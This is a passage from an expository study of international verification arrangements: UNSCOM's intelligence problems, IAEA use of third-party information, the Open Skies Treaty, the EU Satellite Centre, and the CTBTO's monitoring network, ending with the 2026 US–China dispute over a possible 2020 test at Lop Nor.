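Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, made the most serious allegation. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* reported his claim that the United States and Britain had used information from UNSCOM when they bombed Iraq that December. Neither government confirmed this. If Ritter was right, inspectors had gathered information that helped pilots choose their targets, which is close to what North Korea had said it feared in 1993.

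### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq stopped co-operating with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December, just before the bombing. The spying reports did not cause their departure, but made it much harder to send them back. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999), published in the New York Times on 8 January, quoted diplomats and officials who doubted that the inspection system would survive. Some feared that the affair would damage other United Nations disarmament work. Gellman later judged that the commission's reliance on contributing governments had "helped destroy" it, which seems fair.

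Iraq had lied to the inspectors for years about its weapons, but its accusations of American spying were at least partly right, and every government that wanted the inspections to end could now point this out. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

### Intelligence in one direction

According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a United Nations panel had already recommended in the spring of 1999 that inspectors be United Nations employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Experts paid and promoted by a defence ministry have an obvious reason to keep it informed. The panel also wanted monitoring to serve only the Security Council's resolutions.

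Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, insisted that governments that gave the commission tips and images would get nothing back except what it reported to the Security Council. The commission kept tight control of the intelligence it received, and it could compare new satellite images with an archive of 14,000 pictures, according to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear weapons, argued that completely cutting off the flow of information from inspectors to governments would be "shortsighted". An analyst who suggests a site needs to hear what inspectors saw there before suggesting a better one, and the institute thought such exchanges had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s. It wanted two-way sharing under a controlled procedure. That might have worked with a disinterested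 supplier of intelligence. After 1999, though, a commission that reported privately to Washington would have had little chance of convincing anyone that it was independent, so Blix's one-way rule was probably justified despite the loss of feedback to analysts.

Rules about which way intelligence flowed could not ensure that it was accurate. When UNMOVIC went into Iraq in November 2002, the American and British governments were sure that it would find banned weapons. Britain promised Blix intelligence and said it did not want to compromise his independence. But according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, it also thought UNMOVIC needed to "bolster its credibility with some in the US". A state that supplies intelligence can therefore put pressure on inspectors without altering the evidence, by letting them know what it expects a credible inspectorate to find.

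Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that inspectors in a closed society like Iraq's needed information from defectors and intelligence agencies, but had to analyse it critically. One tip had led inspectors to documents. But Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had also shown the Council satellite images of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was removing banned weapons before an inspection. Blix said the images were taken several weeks apart and the movement could just as easily have been routine.

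The IAEA had an even clearer success in March, when it found that papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. The finding did not stop the invasion. The United States had given the IAEA copies of the papers only weeks earlier, although it had relied on the claim of a purchase for months.

### The atomic agency and information from third parties

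The IAEA never adopted a one-way rule of this kind. Under its statute, each member should provide whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so members decide what to share. The main protection is the agency staff's assessment of the information after they receive it. In a statement quoted by the International Crisis Group, Yukiya Amano, who led the agency from 2009 to 2019, said that it did not take any information "at face value" and reviewed everything from third parties against its other evidence.

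In 2011 Yukiya Amano, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, based partly on intelligence from member states. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Russia protested, and its diplomats began using the phrase "intelligence-driven" to describe the kind of safeguards they opposed. Other member states asked how far the IAEA intended to tailor its inspections to each country, and Amano responded in 2014 with a long supplementary report to the agency's Board.

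The dispute resumed after 2018, when Israel announced that it had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Iran dismissed the resulting questions as based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services, almost the words North Korea had used 25 years earlier. A critique in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, complains that the agency has no mechanism that its members understand and trust for handling such information. That complaint is reasonable, but the critique's further claim that third-party information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance is overstated, since in North Korea the agency's own samples came first.

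An accused state may also be unable to examine the evidence. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of its information about Iran's suspected weapons work only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Suppliers have reason to set such conditions, because a document can reveal who stole it. But the restrictions let Iran call the papers forgeries without explaining them line by line. Other governments had to decide whether to trust an assessment of documents that most of them had not seen.

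## European sharing of images: the Open Skies Treaty and the EU Satellite Centre

The IAEA could not give Iran copies of much of the evidence against it. The Open Skies Treaty avoided that problem by giving every party, including the state photographed, a right to copies of the aerial photographs taken under it. Each party interpreted the photographs for itself. The EU Satellite Centre (SatCen), near Madrid, helps states without satellites in a different way. Its analysts study satellite images obtained from others and give all EU members a common interpretation.

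### Who could fly over whom

The *Treaty on Open Skies* revived Eisenhower's idea of mutual aerial photography. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It could not enter into force until every state with a large quota of flights had ratified it, so Russia was able to delay it until January 2002.

Each party accepts a set number of flights over its territory each year, called its passive quota. It may not make more flights than it accepts, and any two parties have a right to the same number of flights over each other. No party may use more than half of another's passive quota, or make more than half of the flights it is allowed over a single country. Larger countries generally have larger quotas. The negotiators agreed on a first distribution of flights, which used at most three-quarters of each quota. It gave eleven parties the right to fly over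 Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (Benelux) also counted as one party.

| Party | Yearly flights it had to accept | First flights over Russia and Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 8 |
| Germany | 12 | 3 |
| France | 12 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 3 |
| Canada | 12 | 2 |
| Italy | 12 | 2 |
| Turkey | 12 | 2 |
| Norway | 7 | 2 |
| Benelux | 6 | 1 |
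| Denmark | 6 | 1 |
| Poland | 6 | 1 |

Twenty of these 28 flights went to states other than the United States, and in 1992 none of those states owned a military reconnaissance satellite. Norway had reason to worry about violations of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces that were too small to interest Washington. It could now choose what to photograph in Russia twice a year, and Russia could do the same over Norway. Smaller neighbours could also check each other. Hungary and Romania, which had long quarrelled over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, each received one flight over the other.

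The observing state must give at least 72 hours' notice of a flight. It submits the route only after its team arrives, and the team must then wait at least another 24 hours before taking off. The observed state may propose changes for reasons such as bad weather, but they may not put any point on its territory, including military bases, out of reach. It can prohibit a flight only if it breaks the treaty's rules, and must then explain why in writing to all the parties.

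States consented to observation flights when they joined Open Skies, which was a large improvement on the French plan of 1978, under which the accused state could refuse an investigation. If the invented neighbours Tavia and Ordan had belonged to such a treaty, Ordan would still have had about four days to drive its tanks out of the forbidden strip. Open Skies was therefore much better for observing airfields, depots and slow troop build-ups than for observing anything that could move overnight.

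### Cameras, crews and film

Optical cameras may have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record heat, and three metres for radar, which works through cloud. Cameras take sharper pictures from lower down, so each has a minimum height. If a pilot descends below it to get under the clouds, the observed state can have the camera switched off.

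The treaty's resolution limit of 30 centimetres was generous in 1992. By the thresholds in the Canadian study that Dorn summarised, that resolution is enough to recognise a tank and nearly enough to identify its type. The best American satellites were two or three times sharper, so the treaty gave the United States few images it could not take itself, and the smaller parties gained most. The treaty also required every sensor to be commercially available to all parties, so rich states could not use better sensors than poorer ones were able to buy.

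That advantage has shrunk as commercial satellite images have improved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, notes that images with a resolution of 25 centimetres are now on sale. A small state no longer needs a treaty to get a sharp picture of a Russian airfield, although aircraft still have some advantages because they can fly under high cloud and photograph a place from the side.

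Most of the treaty's detailed rules exist to stop either side from cheating with the equipment. Before an aircraft's first mission, any party may take part in certifying it and its sensors. When the aircraft arrives, the host inspects it and checks that covers, which can be removed only from outside, kept the cameras from working on the way in. The host also puts two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor for each station from which the visitors operate a sensor.

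The host may insist on supplying the aircraft, but it must then fit the best sensors the treaty permits and let the visitors inspect them and send representatives on the flight. Whichever side supplies the aircraft, both sides watch the cameras at work. The treaty also bans equipment for collecting electronic signals. Eavesdropping of the kind that discredited UNSCOM is much harder when the other side has searched the aircraft and has someone sitting beside each operator.

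The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight. After landing, both sides watch the film being sealed in a container, and the state that develops it must let two officials from the other state observe every step. The observing state normally keeps the original, and the observed state gets a first-generation copy. If there are two originals, the state that did not provide the aircraft chooses between them. Digital cameras have since replaced film on many flights, but the purpose of the procedure is still to prevent either government from later claiming that the other doctored a picture. Each has its own copy, and its officials saw where it came from.

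### Taking part without an aircraft

The observing state sends a report on each flight to all the other parties within seven days. The report gives the route, the times and roughly how much data each sensor collected. Any party may then order copies of the images, provided it tells the observed state. A country that never flies can therefore see what others have photographed and examine the same pictures. After the Vela flash of 1979, Angola and Mozambique had no such right to the American data.

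A party without an aircraft can take part in observation flights as well as order copies of images from other parties' flights. The treaty allows it to use another party's aircraft, fly in one supplied by the host state, or send its officers on another party's mission. It may also transfer its flights to another party if the state to be overflown agrees. Several states can form a group and redistribute flights among themselves.

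A group of mostly smaller NATO members shared a camera pod for Open Skies flights that could be mounted under a Hercules transport aircraft, which many of them already owned. After Germany lost its only Open Skies aircraft in a collision off the African coast in 1997, it flew its missions in other countries' aircraft for two decades and did not get a new one of its own until 2019.

The Open Skies Treaty lets states share aircraft and photographs, but it provides no common analysts to find the tanks in a picture and decide whether they matter. A government with a small intelligence service could therefore learn much less than the United States from the same photograph. The United States could also compare the photograph with its own satellite images and intercepted signals.

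The Open Skies Consultative Commission, which includes all the parties, must agree by consensus to admit a new state to the treaty. Turkey used this rule to keep out Cyprus, which wanted to join. Sweden and Finland, which then belonged to no alliance, joined soon after the treaty entered into force.

### Disputes and two withdrawals

The parties made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020. Some of the most useful were outside the treaty's quotas. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, Ukraine invited an American aircraft to fly over its territory with observers from Canada, France, Germany, Romania and Britain. The flight was mainly a show of support, since the United States already had satellites over Ukraine. But Open Skies pictures were meant to be shared, while the United States could not easily have shown its secret satellite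 pictures to everyone.

Territorial disputes did much to weaken the treaty. Flights must stay ten kilometres away from the border of a neighbouring state that is not a party. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, and then applied the ten-kilometre rule along their borders. Georgia and nearly all other states regarded the regions as Georgian, so they held that the rule did not apply. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012. The dispute later blocked agreement on quotas for 2018, and the parties made no ordinary flights that year, even though the treaty provides for the previous year's distribution to continue when quota talks fail.

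Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. In September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a large military exercise, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that every point must remain open to observation. But other states could complain only to the commission, where Russia alone could block a decision.

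The United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 and left that November. It cited the Russian restrictions and complained that Russia used its own flights to photograph American infrastructure. Several European governments, including France, Germany and Sweden, publicly regretted the decision. They shared the American complaints about Russia but did not think leaving was the right response. The treaty provided for a conference to discuss the withdrawal, but they could not use it to stop the United States from leaving.

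The Pentagon promised to explore giving its allies more images to fill any gap. This was well meant, but it would have returned them to their position before 1992, when they relied on what Washington chose to show them. The United States could leave the treaty with little loss because its satellites already gave it more than the treaty did. Its allies could not so easily replace what they were losing, and they had much less influence on whether the treaty survived.

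The treaty continued for about a year with Russia as its only large military power outside the Western alliance. Russia asked the remaining parties for written guarantees that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States and that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. They declined to give new guarantees. The treaty already restricted flight data to the parties and to the treaty's purposes, so they had formally promised most of what Russia wanted. Russia's concern was still reasonable, because most of them were American allies who exchanged intelligence with Washington every day, and Russia could no longer fly over the United States in return. Russia began to withdraw in January 2021 and had left by 18 December.

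The treaty remains in force for the thirty-two parties left after Russia withdrew. They can fly over one another and order the images. Belarus was still a party when Russia left, but hardly any of the others has reason to fear an attack from another member. Russia invaded Ukraine two months after withdrawing. If Russia had stayed in the treaty, Open Skies flights would probably have added little to what commercial satellites had already shown of the build-up, but Russia would at least have had to accept the flights or refuse them in front of 30 other governments.

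### A centre without satellites

The 1991 Gulf War showed European governments how much they depended on American images, which led the Western European Union to decide that year to create the Satellite Centre (SatCen). SatCen dates its foundation to 1992. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the centre opened in 1993 at Torrejón de Ardoz, outside Madrid, and became a European Union agency in 2002.

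The EU Satellite Centre (SatCen) closely resembles the first stage of the French plan of 1978, which proposed a common centre with its own analysts and no satellites, though France wanted that centre to serve the whole world. The two biggest obstacles to the French plan were the superpowers' refusal to hand over pictures and members' fear of being exposed to their neighbours. These hardly arose for SatCen because its members could buy some of the images they needed by the 1990s, were already allies or close partners, and mostly looked at other people's territory.

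The member states oversee the centre through their ambassadors on the EU's Political and Security Committee. The High Representative, who runs the Union's foreign policy, gives it operational direction. The Council of the EU and the High Representative plan much of its work around a list of intelligence priorities. Individual governments and EU missions can also submit requests, as can some outside bodies, including the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. SatCen works for the EU's border agency, Frontex, under a separate agreement. A small member state can therefore influence what SatCen studies, but it has to compete with other users for the analysts' time.

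SatCen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 6,384 products for the year, a record and 14 per cent more than in 2024. More than a thousand went to IRINI, the naval operation that enforces the United Nations arms embargo on Libya, and 1,157 went to Frontex. The EU's monitoring mission in Georgia, which watches the lines around the two breakaway regions that caused so much trouble for Open Skies, received 27 detailed reports. SatCen, whose director calls it "a success, and a jewel", compiled these figures itself, and they do not measure accuracy. A product may be anything from a quick check on a ship to a long study of a missile base, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that members know more.

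SatCen's staff is small for that output. At the end of 2025 it had 152 employees, 52 of them temporary, and 20 experts on loan from nine member states. It planned to spend about 11 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, and to raise member states' contributions to its general and pension budgets by nearly 14 per cent. It began purchases worth €9.5 million during the year. The European Commission pays for some of its work on border security and external action, and a common EU fund reimburses it for supporting military operations.

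SatCen sends its products to all 27 member states and to EU bodies that need them. Malta, which has no reconnaissance satellite, receives the same report on a Libyan port as France, which has several. SatCen shares more than Open Skies did, because its reports include an analyst's explanation of what the images show. It also trains national officials in subjects from radar images to the nuclear fuel cycle, so that they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

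### Where the pictures come from

For its core work in 2025, SatCen bought 6,383 commercial satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. They covered some 640,000 square kilometres, or about 100 square kilometres each. That is plenty for checking chosen ports and bases but far too little for searching a country the size of Russia, so somebody usually has to suggest where to look.

EU providers supplied 8 per cent of SatCen's data in 2011 and now supply about 80 per cent. SatCen fairly presents this as a gain in European independence. Companies can refuse to sell images, and governments can tell them to refuse, but SatCen has more influence over a European supplier than over an American company that needs a US government licence.

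Sharing images from members' military satellites is more sensitive. France, Italy and Spain, which built the Helios reconnaissance satellites together, agreed in the 1990s to supply the centre with images on terms they set themselves. Spain has given SatCen access to its radar satellite PAZ under an agreement signed in January 2024, and SatCen is expanding cooperation with France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. It has also been working on a common hub through which governments could exchange classified images. All of this is voluntary, so a member can withhold any image it does not want to share, as the superpowers could have done under the French plan.

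If a government refuses to provide an image, SatCen can keep working. It can buy a somewhat less sharp image elsewhere, ask another member, or use free images from the EU's own Sentinel satellites. The Sentinel images are too coarse for counting vehicles but good for watching ships, floods and large construction sites. The French plan had no such alternatives in 1978. The EU is now also testing its own governmental observation service, and SatCen is helping to design the pilot.

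### Allies and rivals

SatCen also lost a major member when the United Kingdom, a founding member of the Western European Union, left the EU in January 2020 and stopped contributing its share of the budget. The centre kept operating, and its output has since reached record levels. It had never monitored Britain, and it could still buy images of other countries, such as Libya.

Russia's departure from Open Skies was far more damaging because it removed from the treaty the territory that most of the other parties wanted to photograph. The remaining parties could not make up for that loss with money or goodwill. Allies can sustain an arrangement mostly by continuing to fund it, but one between rivals lasts only if each keeps letting the others observe its territory.

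Sharing images among allies is easier, but it leaves out the other side in a dispute. SatCen's members have no treaty right to observe each other through it, and the countries they observe have no right to its reports. Under Open Skies, by contrast, Hungary could photograph a Romanian air base and give Romania the evidence. Georgia, which is not an EU member, has no automatic claim even to the reports that SatCen prepares for the EU mission in Georgia.

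Common reports do not guarantee a common policy either. In 2003, a year after taking over the Satellite Centre, the EU's governments split bitterly over the invasion of Iraq. They disagreed as much about what to do as about what was there, and better images would not have settled the disagreement about what to do.

A Polish or Estonian official can now ask SatCen what has changed at a Russian base, will probably get a better answer than an Open Skies flight would have provided, and can share it with 26 other governments. But unlike on an Open Skies flight, Russia takes no part in collecting the images and receives no copies, so it can dismiss them as a Western fabrication, much as North Korea did with satellite images in 1993.

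## The nuclear test ban's shared monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. Its International Monitoring System has stations and laboratories in 89 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, and all 187 states that had signed the treaty by the end of 2025 may use the data. Russia would find it harder to dismiss the system's recordings of nuclear explosions than the EU's pictures of Russian bases, because it had no part in making the pictures but hosts some of the system's instruments and receives all its data.

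The nuclear test ban's monitoring network is the fullest case of pooled monitoring so far. Unlike Open Skies or the EU Satellite Centre, it shares sensors, data and analysts among states that distrust each other. The treaty has never entered into force, so a preparatory commission in Vienna runs the network provisionally. The commission usually goes by the name of the body it is preparing, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO).

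### Twenty years of rehearsal

In 1976, two years before France proposed its satellite agency, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. The group had to work out how countries could exchange seismic records to detect underground nuclear tests. The scientists kept meeting through the tense early 1980s because they did not have to agree on whether to ban tests. Governments did not begin negotiating the treaty until 1994.

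They also ran trials. In the first, in late 1984, stations in 37 countries sent each other the arrival times and strengths of seismic waves over the communications network that weather services use. In the second, in 1991, stations exchanged full recordings of the waves, and four experimental centres analysed them. The third, which began in January 1995, used a single centre near Washington that became the prototype for the one in Vienna. By the time negotiators wrote the verification article, seismologists from both Cold War alliances had already operated a rough version of the system together.

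Nobody tested the satellite agency in this way. Trials would not have changed the superpowers' minds about their secret images, but they would have shown other governments whether a common interpretation centre would be useful to them.

### Four kinds of sensor

The network uses four technologies, according to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026). Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, and hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans. Infrasound stations measure air-pressure waves too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases such as xenon.

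The treaty provides for 337 facilities, and 307 of them met its technical standards at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Facility | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | 73 | 80 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 14 | 16 |

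Eleven stations are enough to cover the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres under water with little loss. On land, the network relies mainly on seismic stations, which can locate an explosion and often distinguish it from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake is a sideways slip and produces relatively strong shear waves. Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, and the wind may take weeks to carry radioactive material to them. They also pick up xenon from reactors and from factories that make medical isotopes, so analysts have to subtract a constantly changing background.

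### From the station to every capital

Most stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time by satellite, cable, mobile network or internet. Auxiliary seismic stations send theirs when the centre requests them. Software then looks for signals at different stations that could have a common source. A wave reaches nearer stations first, so the differences in arrival time show where and when it began. Analysts check and correct the software's list of events and publish it as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

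The centre sends the signatories both the raw recordings and its own analysis, about 36 gigabytes a day. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything the centre stores. A government that suspects the analysts of carelessness or bias can therefore repeat the analysis from the recordings. The plain-language reports that France planned for the satellite agency would not have allowed this.

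The network's main weakness is that host states own and operate the stations. In August 2019 an accident at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed several people and released radiation. Within days, radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and two more Russian stations followed. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary, which was roughly correct because the treaty is not in force. Although the accident was not a nuclear test, a government could withhold data in the same way after one.

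If a country cut off data from the monitoring stations it hosts to hide a nuclear test, stations in other countries would still record the shock, and the sudden loss of data would itself look suspicious. The design depends on having so many host countries that no single one can prevent the network from detecting a test.

### Who pays

The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, which it counts as $139 million. That is much less than the expected cost of a single close-look satellite. The United Nations experts put that at $150 million a year, or nearly $600 million in today's money.

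Signatories share the cost according to the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income. The United States and China together owe about two-fifths. A country on the lowest rate, 0.001 per cent, owes roughly $1,400 a year. Under the treaty, each party will have one vote in the plenary whatever it pays, but will lose that vote if it owes two years' contributions. Equal voting settles the question of weighted votes that worried Dupuy about the satellite agency, at least while the large contributors keep paying.

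Members' payments have become less reliable. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. The poorest members owe so little that they cannot account for most of the shortfall. Members also froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, while much of the equipment is wearing out.

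The treaty leaves the routine running costs of auxiliary seismic stations to the host country. A wealthy country with its own earthquake service can easily cover them. Some developing countries could not keep their stations working, and the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to pay for repairs. Two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025. It would have been better to share these costs from the start, since a gap in Indonesia's coverage affects everyone who relies on the network.

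### Common data and separate judgements

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which sets out the data centre's functions, leaves verification to states, which make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test. The centre, in Vienna, monitors events and can describe their location, size and depth. It may also set aside events that look natural, such as earthquakes too deep for anyone to have drilled to.

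This division answers much of the American objection of 1979 that a shared agency might contradict a government's own conclusions. The CTBTO can publish data that conflict with an accusation, but it has no power to rule on whether a state has conducted a nuclear test. However, a foreign ministry without a seismologist receives an accurate description of a tremor and still has to judge whether it was a test.

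Once the treaty is in force, a party that doubts another state's compliance will have several ways to pursue the matter, none of which requires a satellite or a powerful ally. It can ask the suspected state directly for an explanation, which that state must give within 48 hours. It can also ask the head of the organisation for any relevant information the staff hold, or ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation on its behalf.

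### National technical means beside the network

Article IV gives all parties an equal right of verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities". Unlike the ABM Treaty, the test ban gives all parties the same basic means of verification. Better-equipped states may keep their own national technical means (NTM), and any party may use information from NTM, provided it obtains the information in line with international law and respects the sovereignty of other states.

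A party may not interfere with the shared network or with another party's national technical means (NTM). The test ban has no general prohibition on concealment like the one in the ABM Treaty, and a party may protect sensitive sites unrelated to testing. During an inspection, however, it may not use this right to conceal a test.

National evidence matters most when a party asks for an on-site inspection. The party may base its request on the network's data, on technical information from NTM, or on both. A defector's report would not be enough. During the negotiations, China objected to letting intelligence from rich countries trigger inspections, while the United States refused to exclude its best evidence. Both had a reasonable case. American sensors might detect a small test that the network had missed, but the other members of the Council would then have to consider evidence that only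 one government could have collected, as the IAEA's Board did when it was shown images in 1993.

The voting rule gives some protection against a weak case. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, which is between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34). The treaty divides the seats among six regions, and the three largest groups hold 29 between them, so a state requesting an inspection needs votes from at least four regions. NATO members could not approve an inspection alone. China and Russia have no veto, but any 22 members could block a request by voting against it or abstaining.

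The timetable is fast because the evidence decays:

- The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself.
- The Council decides within 96 hours of the request.
- Inspectors arrive within six days of the request.
- They may stay for 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more.

A state accused of a nuclear test cannot refuse an inspection, because it consented to inspections when it joined the treaty. If the invented state of Tavia suspected its neighbour Ordan of a test, it could request an inspection using only recordings from Vienna, and Ordan would have less than a week to remove the evidence. Traces of an underground test are also much harder to remove than a column of tanks. Inspectors would look for aftershocks and for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of the gas decays every 35 days.

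None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia, also a signatory, withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Ratifications by other states, such as Tonga's in July 2026 (listed in the CTBTO's *Press Releases*), do not count towards the 44. The organisation trains inspectors anyway, and Namibia agreed to host a full exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

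Requiring all 44 listed states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect was a serious mistake, because it let any one of them block inspections everywhere. The monitoring network can operate only because governments agreed to build and run it without waiting for the treaty to take effect.

### Six North Korean tests

North Korea conducted the only announced nuclear tests of this century, and the network detected all six. The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 stations recorded it although the network was far from complete. The second, in May 2009, had a magnitude of 4.5, and 61 stations recorded it. The third, in February 2013, reached 4.9 and registered at 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations. Two tests in 2016 measured about 4.8 and 5.1. More than a hundred stations recorded the last and largest test, of magnitude 6.1, in September 2017.

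The radioactive evidence was patchier. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that could have come from the test site. In 2009 no station found any. In 2013 a station at Takasaki, Japan, detected xenon 55 days after the test. The network therefore proved very good at detecting and locating explosions, but much less dependable at showing that they were nuclear.

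These cases were also politically easy because North Korea announced each test, usually within hours. Nobody had to weigh a denial against the seismic data. The harder case involved a much smaller signal and a government that denied conducting a test.

### The dispute over June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after the New START treaty expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of secret nuclear testing in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. ThePrint quotes him as saying that China had conducted one such test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that the air absorbs part of the blast and a weaker wave enters the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

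The organisation's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied in a statement the same day (CTBTO, 2026). He said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

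On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement to rebut the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The statement was a fair answer to the claim that everyone could see a test in the data, but it did not prove China's innocence, because Floyd had also said how small an explosion might go undetected.

The United States then gave details in a talk in Washington on 17 February by Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nor test site, about 720 kilometres away. He thought there was very little chance that it was anything else, and he ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast. The station, PS23, belongs to the shared network, so China, Kazakhstan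 and every other signatory already had the recording on which Washington built its public case.

This allowed the CTBTO to respond with details of its own. Floyd's statement of 17 February confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and gave their coordinates. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

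Yeaw had described a single explosion. The coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, though the estimates for such weak signals may be very inaccurate. With many stations, analysts can locate an event from the times its waves arrive at each one, but with one station they must use the wave's direction and the time between the arrivals of the compression and shear waves. The shear wave of a very small event can also be lost in the background noise, which deprives analysts of the best clue to whether the source was an earthquake.

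The 2020 signal was faint. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Ground motion increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so even the weakest of these tests shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

A small magnitude does not rule out a larger bomb in a cavity. For explosions in hard rock at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists have used the formula

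magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. If a cavity muffled the explosion by a factor of 70, which experts often cite as the practical maximum, the true yield would have been nearly 400 tonnes. This estimate is rough, because the rock at Lop Nor may behave differently and few cavities would work so well. The American account is therefore physically possible, but it depends heavily on decoupling, for which the United States has published no evidence.

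The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* notes that the American officials gave no yield for the alleged test. Yeaw mentioned "additional data" but did not release any, so other governments could check only the part of his case that came from the network. The public evidence proves neither the charge nor China's flat denial.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), Kitov re-examined the day's recordings by waveform cross-correlation, which compares a faint signal with the known signals of earlier events from the same area. He lists three possibilities: an event too small for the network, one that the data centre had missed, or no event at all. The shared data are valuable partly because a scientist could do this within weeks, without asking the US or Chinese government for anything.

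Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the network was "never meant to stand alone" and that the treaty's negotiators had foreseen disputes over very small explosions (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). They intended inspections to settle these disputes, but China and the United States have both helped to keep the inspection provisions out of force. Floyd suggested voluntary steps in the meantime. China could invite inspectors to Lop Nor, but any argon-37 from June 2020 would have decayed years ago.

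The network is more useful for refuting rumours of nuclear tests than for detecting a well-hidden one. In April 2026, Floyd rejected persistent social media claims that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 had been covert nuclear tests, Rudaw reported. When he spoke, Iran was under a ceasefire after six weeks of war over its nuclear facilities, and an unanswered rumour could have done real damage.

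### States with few analysts

A government gains little from equal access to the data if it has no one who can read a seismogram. The usual remedy is a national data centre, which may be a small office in a university or geological survey, with a secure connection to the CTBTO in Vienna. In 2022 the CTBTO began a programme to give every signatory a centre. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set up or revive one, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025, and had supplied equipment to 19.

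The CTBTO also gives away a software package called "NDC in a box", which contains tools for finding events and examining their signals. The version for radioactivity includes the same analysis program that staff in Vienna use. Around 560 people took part in 24 training events in 2025, some held in French or Spanish. A separate fund brought experts from 16 countries, including Madagascar, Bolivia and Uganda, to the technical meetings where members discuss how the network should work.

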